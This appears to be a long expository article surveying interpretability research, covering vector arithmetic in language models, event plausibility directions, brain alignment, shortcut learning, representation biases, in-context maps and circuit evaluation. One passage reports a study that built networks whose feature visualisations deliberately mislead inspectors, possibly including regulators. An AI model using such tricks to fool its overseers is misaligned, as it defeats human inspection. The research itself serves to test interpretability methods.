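The idea of an operation stored as a vector comes from Word2Vec, a 2013 system that gives each word one fixed vector. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes Word2Vec's best-known result, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in GPT2-Medium. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. The MLP at layer 19 caused the switch by adding a vector v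 to the stream:

stream for "Poland" + v ≈ stream for "Warsaw"

The researchers saved v and inserted it while the model processed the meaningless text "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", and nothing in the text suggests capitals. When v replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers, the top token became "Beijing".

The results were weaker over the full set of countries. On average, the right capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd in the model's ranking, and it came first 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. The capital vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, perhaps because GPT2-Medium had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals. Using the vector in a single layer was not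 enough to put the right answer first.

Since v is the same for every country, it can't contain the individual facts, which must lie elsewhere, for example in how the vectors for countries and cities are arranged. This suggests why the method should fail when several inputs share an answer. If Argentina + v = Spanish and Mexico + v = Spanish, then Argentina and Mexico must have the same vector. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism for countries and their languages, people and their nationalities, or animals and their kinds. Results for noun plurals were also mostly negative, although each noun in that task has only one plural.

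The mechanism seems to matter mainly for recalling facts from training. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, cut its accuracy at capitalising colour words to 1%. Accuracy fell much less when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, which attention heads can do. In another model, GPT-J, the vectors worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and the past tense.

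These models are old, but later work supports a narrower version of the idea. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) points out that a model's activation for "boat" also has to encode facts unrelated to the word's meaning, such as its first letter and its rhyme with "coat". It argues that Word2Vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the activation that holds meaning. Another part supports arithmetic on spelling, such as finding a word's first letter. The capital vector is therefore like a rule in that one operation works on many inputs, but it is much less reliable than a rule in a computer program.

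### Telling the improbable from the impossible

Researchers also test a model's concepts by checking whether it distinguishes unusual events from impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Brown, Johns Hopkins and Google DeepMind, studied four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because "yesterday" is the wrong kind of thing to use.

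Earlier studies had judged models by the probability they gave to each sentence, which also depends on things like word choice. Lepori and colleagues instead took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, recorded the activation at the final full stop of each, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (activation for probable sentence − activation for impossible sentence)

They classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activation had the larger dot product with v. They used one dataset to build a separate vector for every pair of categories, then tested the vectors on three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probabilities, sometimes by a large margin. The vectors also handled pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.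 Results for smaller models were mixed, and probabilities were better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

Inconceivable sentences became distinguishable from the other three categories first, whether the researchers compared models by size, layers by depth or stages of training. The distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged last. Young children also struggle with that distinction, although it may simply be the subtlest difference among the four categories for any learner.

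The researchers then used the vectors to predict how people would classify events. They measured each sentence along three of the vectors and fitted a simple statistical model to the share of people who chose each category, always testing it on a sentence left out of the fitting. Some predictions from Gemma 2 9B show how this compares with using sentence probability:

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
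|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also did better than the alternatives across three sets of human judgements, including at predicting which sentences people would disagree about.

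There is less evidence that models use these directions. The researchers steered two models by adding the vectors to their activations while the models completed 30 unfinished sentences. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally suggested "spoon". When steered towards "impossible", its suggestions included "new song" and "video game". The unsteered model also assigned lower probabilities to the continuations as the intended category moved from improbable to inconceivable. But a Llama model steered towards "inconceivable" still suggested hitting a ball with a "bat". The researchers compared steering with no steering, not with equally strong steering in a random direction, so some of the strangeness may come from disturbing the model. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

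### Early answers and human hesitation

People sometimes think of a tempting wrong answer before the right one. Asked for the capital of Illinois, someone might think of Chicago before remembering Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same pattern across a model's layers. They used the logit lens to calculate a difference at each layer:

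Δ = log p(right answer) − log p(tempting answer)

If Δ is −0.5, −2, 1 and 3 over four layers, the model favours Chicago most strongly at the second layer and settles on Springfield at the third. The researchers call the layer where the right answer takes a lasting lead the "time to decision". They also measure the size of the reversal. Where m is the lowest value of Δ, and m is negative, this is

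change of mind = min(0, final Δ) − m

In the example it is 0 − (−2) = 2. If the right answer leads throughout, the change of mind is zero.

They tested 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, on capitals, animal categories, gender stereotypes and logical arguments. Models generally took longer to settle on an answer when a wrong one was tempting. Their preference between answers also shifted more in these cases for capitals and animals, but not for stereotypes or logic. On capitals with a tempting wrong answer, the smallest GPT-2 model favoured the wrong answer throughout, the largest Llama model favoured the right one, and the middle-sized OLMo-2 13B switched from wrong to right.

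The researchers next asked whether these measures could predict human difficulty. In one task, 56 people typed the names of capitals while software recorded every keystroke, including corrections. In another, from an earlier study, 108 people used a mouse to choose an animal's category, and the cursor's path showed whether they first moved towards the wrong one. Other data covered the logical arguments and distorted photographs. The researchers used two vision transformers for the photographs.

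The layer measures were useful only if they improved on predictions from the model's final output alone, which they did in many combinations of model, task and human measure. Many other combinations showed almost no relationship. Larger models were often better at predicting people's accuracy and response times on logic, but worse on animal categories.

These results show that similar questions are hard for people and models, but not that the difficulty arises in the same way. A model may favour Chicago because it appears more often than Springfield in the training text, while people may think of Chicago first because they hear about it more. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the two processes and don't claim that any layer corresponds to a moment in human thought. They also leave open whether one run of a model is more like one person or the average of many people.

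### When sight contradicts memory

Someone looking at a blue strawberry can still say that most strawberries are red. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, tested whether models that take both images and text can do the same. They changed the colours of familiar objects and made pictures of objects with unusual relative sizes. They asked the models about either "this" strawberry, which requires looking at the picture, or "most" strawberries, which requires general knowledge.

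The three models often relied on the picture even when the question was about most strawberries. Early layers favoured the remembered answer, and the visible one took over in the middle to late layers, though some models switched back and forth before answering. The remembered answer became slightly stronger again in later layers, so the image did not erase it completely.

The researchers then added steering vectors to the activations to push each model towards sight or memory. On average, they shifted 99.3% of colour answers and 80.8% of size answers from memory to the image. An earlier set of results, broken down by model and direction, shows that the reverse was much harder:

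| Model | Colour: memory to image | Colour: image to memory | Size: memory to image | Size: image to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

For colour, steering shifted answers towards the image most effectively at layers between 16 and 21, depending on the model. It also increased attention to the image far more than changing "most" to "this" did. This partly explains how the vectors work, but steering may exaggerate a process that is weaker in normal use. The study did not test people, so it doesn't show whether human perception and memory compete in a similar way.

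### Predicting brain responses from features

Neuroscientists have compared language models with the brain for several years, often by using a model's activations to predict brain responses to the same sentences. The middle layers tend to give the best predictions. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found the same pattern in three models, both when people were speaking and when they were listening.

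Accurately predicting a brain area's responses from a language model's activations doesn't show what the area responds to, because the activations are hard to interpret too. Critics call this explaining one black box with another. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to address the criticism in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* by replacing the activations with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also included surprisal, the negative log probability of the words, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process.

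Their data came from eight people who listened to 200 sentences three times each in a brain scanner. The scanner measured responses in voxels, small regions that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. For each voxel, the researchers selected a few SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, fitted a weighted sum of those features and surprisal to the responses, and tested the fitted model on other sentences. With a Matryoshka SAE, which learns general features before specific ones, they needed about 18 features per voxel and predicted responses nearly as well as with the full activations.

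Surprisal alone was enough to predict the responses of voxels that responded most to difficult sentences. Predicting voxels that responded to abstract or concrete meanings also required the other features. For example, a feature for places and scenery helped predict 156 of 160 "abstract" voxels, which responded less when the feature was active. Earlier work on the same brain data had identified these groups of voxels, so the results were mainly a check on the method.

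The researchers also examined voxels that responded reliably to language but that the earlier work could not explain. Some responded to sentences about people and relationships. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 voxels that best fitted this profile lay in a region that other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. Only 20 of 86 comparison voxels lay there. The researchers did not choose the voxels by location, which makes the result more convincing. But they did not separately test which brain regions these participants use to think about other people's minds, and the pattern was not clear in the other three participants.

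Across the brain's main language areas, the most useful features were among the first 128 in the SAE, or 0.4% of the total. The researchers conclude that brains and language models share some of their most general features. But they acknowledge that the result may be partly due to averaging over so many neurons, which could hide finer detail.

### Does a match show a shared mechanism?

Two systems can produce the same results in different ways. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way something could happen, from a "how-actually" explanation, which identifies the mechanism that produces it. Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted the positions of the planets well without explaining why they moved.

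They argue that a language model can explain how people process language only if it takes in the same kind of input as people and broadly predicts their behaviour. Its internal parts must also correspond to the brain's, under the same kind of mapping that scientists use to match one person's brain to another's. They conclude that current models meet neither requirement. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is under the model, underestimates how much people struggle with sentences that mislead them at first, like "The old man the boat". Children learn from fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while models are usually trained on thousands of times more. The second requirement is hard even to test, because neuroscientists know less about the stages of language processing than about those of vision.

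Evidence from brain scans can also be misleading. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a well-known study in which even untrained transformers predicted some of the brain's response to sentences. A later analysis of the same data attributed much of the models' success to sentence length and word position. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute avoid the simplest version of this problem because all their sentences had the same number of words and they predicted one response per sentence. But one of their two most widely used features tracked the number of tokens, which is higher when a sentence contains rare words. Some of the match between model and brain may therefore reflect how common the words are rather than what they mean.

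The researchers mostly claim less than this objection assumes. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute say that brains and models presumably arrive at their shared features by very different means. Pavlick thinks it matters little whether people call something in a model "meaning" if researchers can describe precisely what it does. She also told Quanta Magazine that models solve problems in less intelligent ways than they seem to. Suzuki and Sugawara think models can be useful without resembling the brain. If a model learns a grammatical pattern without built-in rules for language, that is evidence against the claim that such rules are necessary to learn it.

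Removing information from a language model can show what its match with brain recordings depends on. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removed one linguistic property at a time from a model's activations and measured how much worse the activations then matched the recordings. Information about sentence structure had the largest effect on how the match varied across layers. The experiment doesn't show whether the brain computes this information in the same way as the model.

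Research on models can also suggest experiments on people. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, the vector separating impossible from inconceivable events correlated with how easily people could picture what a sentence described. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to make this distinction, an idea psychologists had not tested. Researchers could test it by varying how easy impossible events are to picture and seeing whether this changes how often people call them nonsense. A positive result would be evidence about human thought whether or not the model works the same way.

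## How do representations and mechanisms form during training and within a prompt?

Most research on circuits and features examines a model after training. Naomi Saphra thinks this often produces pleasing stories instead of explanations. Her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, compares this approach to explaining an animal's traits without considering evolution. Some structures in a network may be like the human tailbone, left over from an earlier stage and no longer useful.

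Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) describes image classifiers in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, so a classifier doesn't need them, even though they look essential. A network that has already developed them may still rely on them.

Interventions on a finished model only partly show what its components do. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron might represent French, or it might simply interact strongly with many other parts of the model. Saphra suggests also checking when structures appear during training, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise at about the same time as the ability. In one type of language model that fills in masked words, difficult grammar began to improve as soon as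 a particular internal structure formed.

Timing alone shows only a correlation, and Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions. She also accepts that simple claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, need no training history. She advises repeating an analysis on checkpoints, copies of the model saved at several stages of training. She and her colleagues found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds formed clusters that generalised differently. The worse cluster might have contained models that were learning more slowly and would eventually catch up. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but others became more firmly stuck in the worse one. Few people can run such checks on the largest models, because companies rarely release checkpoints and almost never release more than one training run.

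### Why networks learn shortcuts

The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow had learned a shortcut, a feature that works on the training images but doesn't define the class. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research asked why networks learn shortcuts when better features are present. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

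They built artificial data in which they could vary each property independently. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, for example 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature. The network receives only a vector of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

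w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set the size of each feature in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

Even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut, since it carries some information about the label. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce it.

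A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gave a similar result. With ReLU neurons, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature with a = 2 and μ = 1 therefore outweighs a more predictive one with a = 1 and μ = 1.5. The proof uses several approximations, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

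Size also mattered in images. When the researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a standard image classifier relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, classifiers relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in unusual settings. Snow may be such an easy shortcut because it often covers more of a picture than the dog does.

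### When simple and complex features appear

Availability is easy to set in artificial data but hard to measure in a trained network. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, a collaboration between Google DeepMind, Brown and the University of Toulouse, measured a related property. They trained the image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet and used CRAFT to extract 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer. They then calculated how well a linear probe could recover each feature z from every layer:

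complexity of z = 1 − average over layers of I(layer → z)

I is the information about the feature z that a linear probe can extract. An encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but a linear probe would recover almost none of it. Suppose I, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 over four layers for a grass-green feature, and 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 for a whisker feature. Each feature's complexity is one minus its average I over the layers, which gives 0.1 for grass-green and 0.7 for whiskers.

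The simplest features included sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, and the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. The network's residual connections mostly carried simple features forward unchanged once an early layer had computed them, while complex features built up over many layers. Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how long it took to become readable.

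After the first pass through the training data, the network's most important features were not especially simple, but by the end of training they were, and the average complexity of the top 1% had fallen. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of features at each stage, so the fall could also mean that different, simpler features had become important. Their complexity measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which they acknowledge is clearly false early in training. They studied only one network, so the timing may differ in others.

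### Equal use, unequal representation

A network may represent two features very differently even when it computes both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this at Google DeepMind with small networks that received 32 binary inputs. The networks had two separate outputs:

easy = A

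hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to output an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature copies one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one later, but it eventually got both right on every test example. The easy feature still explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5%.

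A simplified layer with four activations shows how these figures could mislead a researcher:

activation = (3e, h, n₁, n₂)

Here e is the easy feature and h the hard one, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The other two entries are noise, and all four are independent. Their variances are 9, 1, 4 and 4, a total of 18, so the easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard one 5.6%. The network can still recover both features perfectly from the signs of the first two entries.

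Using principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the three directions with the most variance retains 17/18 of the variance, or 94%, but loses the hard feature completely, so predictions of h from those directions would be no better than guessing. Results for the trained networks were similar. Two principal components fully preserved the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

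A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could also miss the hard feature. Leaving out the easy feature adds 9 to the squared error, while leaving out the hard one adds only 1. If the penalty for each active latent is between 1 and 9, the SAE lowers its loss by representing the easy feature and omitting the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues raise this concern but did not test it on an SAE.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank, though the easy feature still dominated. The other cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can compute "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These leave different patterns in the activations, which spreads the variance over more directions. When the researchers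 trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the imbalance disappeared. Two networks with the same behaviour can therefore have different activations just because they learned things in a different order, which supports Saphra's case.

Researchers can't correct for the bias toward simple features by assuming that these features always dominate. In one experiment, image classifiers with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Some training settings removed or slightly reversed the bias. Features also tended to explain less variance when they were rarer in the training data or when a transformer had to output them later.

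The imbalance also affects comparisons between systems. Two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. If brains have a similar bias, a language model could predict much of the variance in a brain scan by matching only simple features.

Interventions confirmed that the small network used both features. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction changed only the output that depended on that feature, unless the push was extremely large. But researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based methods, so they may never test the features those methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour and looking for whatever the known features don't explain. This approach is easy to apply to a network with two outputs but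 much harder to apply to a chatbot.

### Memorising words or reading them from context

Training can also remove an ability. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) at Brown studied two ways a language model can work out whether a word is a noun or an adjective. It can memorise that "green" is usually an adjective (an in-weights strategy), or it can infer from "The child sat on the main green" that the word is a noun here (an in-context strategy). When a model can make such inferences even about invented words, as a reader can with "the gluck is wug", the researchers call this structural in-context learning.

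To test for it, they replaced a word's embedding, the vector that the model retrieves for each token, with random numbers. They trained probes to tell nouns from adjectives on checkpoints of BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Accuracy on the random words rose early in training but fell to chance by the end, so the final checkpoint alone would not have shown that the model once had this ability. In sentences like "The happy is dog", where the noun and adjective are swapped, the model increasingly classified familiar words by their identity instead of their position.

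The loss matters most for rare words. The researchers trained small models on an artificial version of the task with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When word frequencies were very uneven, the models memorised the common words and failed on the rare ones. Overall accuracy still looked good because the rare words hardly ever came up.

An existing method called active forgetting prevents this by resetting all embeddings to random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 training steps. The model can't rely on what it has memorised about a word, so it has to learn to use context. With this method, the small models became almost perfect on words they had never seen, but they could no longer store useful facts in the embeddings.

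The Brown group's modification, temporary forgetting, resets the embeddings only during the first part of training. The resulting models used memory for common words and context for rare and new ones. This probably works because the later layers learn a procedure that works with any embedding before the resets stop. Common words then receive enough updates for memorised information to build up, while rare words receive few and still depend on context. By changing when the resets stopped, the researchers could roughly control how much the model relied on memory. A standard method of keeping weights small, which earlier work had used to preserve ordinary in-context learning, did not preserve the structural kind.

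Anand and colleagues also tried a variant of temporary forgetting on OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 Large. During 2,000 steps of further training, they gave about 10% of the tokens in each batch random embeddings, then restored the original embeddings after every step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing an unknown term, whereas ordinary further training left it poor at them. They call this a proof of concept, and they did not test temporary forgetting in the full training of a large model.

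### A map that forms within a prompt

A model's activations can also reorganise while it reads a single prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. In the Harvard-led paper *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "car" and "bird" at random on a grid. They then moved at random from word to neighbouring word and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words they visited, without mentioning the grid.

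The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA. When the prompt was long enough, the words formed a recognisable grid in the model's later layers. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them.

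To measure the fit between activations and graph, they used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between words that are neighbours on the graph:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over neighbouring words i and j

Suppose the graph is a line, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If the activations are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The energy would also be low if all the words had the same activation, but in the plots the activations remained distinct.

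As the prompt grew, the energy fell to its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then suddenly much faster. Larger grids needed longer prompts to reach this turning point, with the required length following a power law. The accuracy curve did not match the one the researchers calculated for a model that only remembered which words it had seen once or twice.

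Park and colleagues suggest that the turning point comes when the prompt contains enough links to connect most of the words into one network. Before then, the model would have only separate fragments and no way to place them relative to one another. They call this explanation a loose analogy, because a proper test would need graphs at least a hundred times larger than theirs.

A test with the days of the week again shows that the principal components with the most variance can miss what a model has learned from its prompt. The researchers put the days on a ring in a shuffled order. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions followed the new order, but the first two components still showed the normal week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

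The model might still do part of the task by copying, as induction heads do. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on two different graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the activations held both layouts in separate subspaces, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Patching late-layer activations from one run into another transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph. Steering vectors also shifted predictions as intended, but control vectors of the same size did not. The researchers conclude that the model probably infers the graph's structure and, in parallel, copies transitions.

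### Can the model use the map?

A layout that helps with the next word may be useless for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Brown, New York University and Google, reproduced the Harvard result in four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models did well when they continued the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although this added only a short gap between reading the walk and using it. Their activations matched the graph at least as well in this case.

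In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", which the model had to apply to a new word. On a 4 × 4 grid, the open models reached only about 40% accuracy. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so failure to learn the rule can't explain all the errors. The activations for the same words also fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

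The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller commercial models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The results for open models are more informative about mechanisms, because the researchers could see that the map was present and that the models largely failed to use it.

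### Combining training theory with circuit analysis

Such experiments show when a representation appears, but they rarely predict the timing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training could do this. They call the theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Two of the 14 authors were at Harvard. The paper points out that the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information, because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training.

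As evidence that a theory is emerging, they cite simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, laws that predict performance as models grow, and patterns that recur in very different networks. They expect the theory to give interpretability a firmer foundation and want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) combines theory, which supplied the prediction rules to look for, with circuit analysis, which showed how a two-layer transformer carried them out. It describes four phases of in-context learning, each matching a different Bayes predictor, the best possible prediction rule under certain assumptions about the data. Tracing the components revealed a sparse circuit for each rule. One was an induction head, though much of its signal passed through an MLP that an induction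 head doesn't need and that the rule alone would not have predicted. With small changes, transformers restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

It is less clear how far this will extend to large language models, where nobody can write down the best prediction rule for ordinary text. Simon and colleagues also say that learning mechanics should mostly describe broad averages and leave out some detail. A theory at that level might predict when a model will start to copy repeated patterns, but researchers would probably still have to examine the model's internals to find out which heads do the copying.

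## How can anyone tell that an explanation of a network is correct?

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head in a model copies surnames. The claim may fit the examples that suggested it, because the head attends to the surname in all of them. It may also pass an intervention test, if replacing the head's output with one from another prompt changes the name the model gives, and beat a simple baseline, if this has a larger effect than replacing a random head's output. It may correctly predict new behavior, such as which name the model will give when a prompt mentions two doctors. A different explanation could still pass all of these tests.

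Sharkey and colleagues list some harder tests. Researchers can use the explanation to predict unusual failures, or replace part of the network with a handmade version and see whether the network still works. In one case, researchers replaced the parts of a vision network that they thought detected curves with simple handmade ones. The hardest test is to compare the method with other tools on practical tasks that were not chosen to favour it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly against linear probes on such tasks.

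### Pictures of what a neuron detects

An explanation can look convincing without describing how a network handles ordinary inputs. To see what a neuron in a vision network detects, researchers often start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. The resulting picture, called a feature visualisation, may show recognisable feathers or eyes. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), a study led from Google DeepMind, examines whether such pictures show how neurons respond to photographs.

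The researchers first built networks whose visualisations were designed to mislead. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation. Its output controlled a new neuron, which copied a feather neuron on photographs and a doughnut neuron on artificial images. The new neuron therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they rearranged the visualisations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use the same method to mislead a regulator.

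Most networks contain no such trick, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If the picture for the "cat" neuron shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, the picture should activate roughly the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This test covered only the last-layer neurons of one network, so other visualisations may do better.

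Geirhos and colleagues also proved that little can be inferred from a neuron's extremes about its behaviour in between. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and maximum at 1. At 0.8, x is 0.8 but x¹⁰ is about 0.11, so someone who knows only the extremes can't even tell which one the output is closer to. The proof limits what a visualisation can guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often visualisations mislead in practice. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real images too.

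### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

For circuits, the usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped how GPT2-Small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Let F(M) be the whole model's average logit difference between the two names, and F(C) the difference when only the circuit C is working. The circuit is:

- faithful if F(C) is close to F(M);
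- complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, so that F(C) and F(M) stay close when researchers remove the same components from both;
- minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary.

The GPT2-Small circuit scored within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%. But this faithfulness was not enough to show that the explanation was correct, because the model had backup heads that took over copying the name when the researchers removed the main ones.

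In a made-up model with three heads, for example, head A copies the right name, which gives a score of 4. Head B has no effect while A works, but gives a score of 3 if A is missing. Head D does nothing on this task.

| Circuit | Circuit's score | Circuit's score without A | Whole model's score without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 3 | 3 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, since the whole model also scores 4. The first is incomplete, because removing A lowers its score to 0 but lowers the model's only to 3. The third is not minimal, because removing D never changes anything. Only the second meets all three criteria. To see that B belongs in it, a researcher has to remove both A and B.

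A circuit with 20 components has more than a million subsets, so nobody checks them all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual shortcut of removing components at random. The result can also depend on whether researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that faithfulness scores change with the method of intervention, and that a circuit can match a model on average but not on individual prompts. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) judges a circuit by whether it can perform the task on its own, and finds that circuits discovered by patching often can't.

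Researchers still struggle to find circuits that meet all three criteria. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. The 189-head set clearly contains heads that matter, but it isn't minimal, and it doesn't match the model, presumably because it leaves out heads that make the model's answers worse.

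### A common benchmark

Papers that introduce a method often test it on their own task and measure. To make comparisons fairer, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables in a model's calculation. The tasks include choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, and the models range from GPT2-Small to Llama 3.1 8B. One of the researchers was at Brown.

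The circuit track defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (model's score − empty circuit's score)

The benchmark calculates f for circuits of several sizes and plots it against size. It uses two measures: the area under the curve, which is larger when circuits perform well, and the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is smaller when circuits match the model. A circuit that does 30% better than the model has an f of 1.3, which improves the first measure and worsens the second.

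The best method overall was attribution patching with gradients averaged along a path, applied to connections instead of whole components. On the names task in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits it found had a distance of 0.01 from the model, compared with 0.29 for ordinary attribution patching on whole components and 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder set of science questions, the best method's distance was 0.22.

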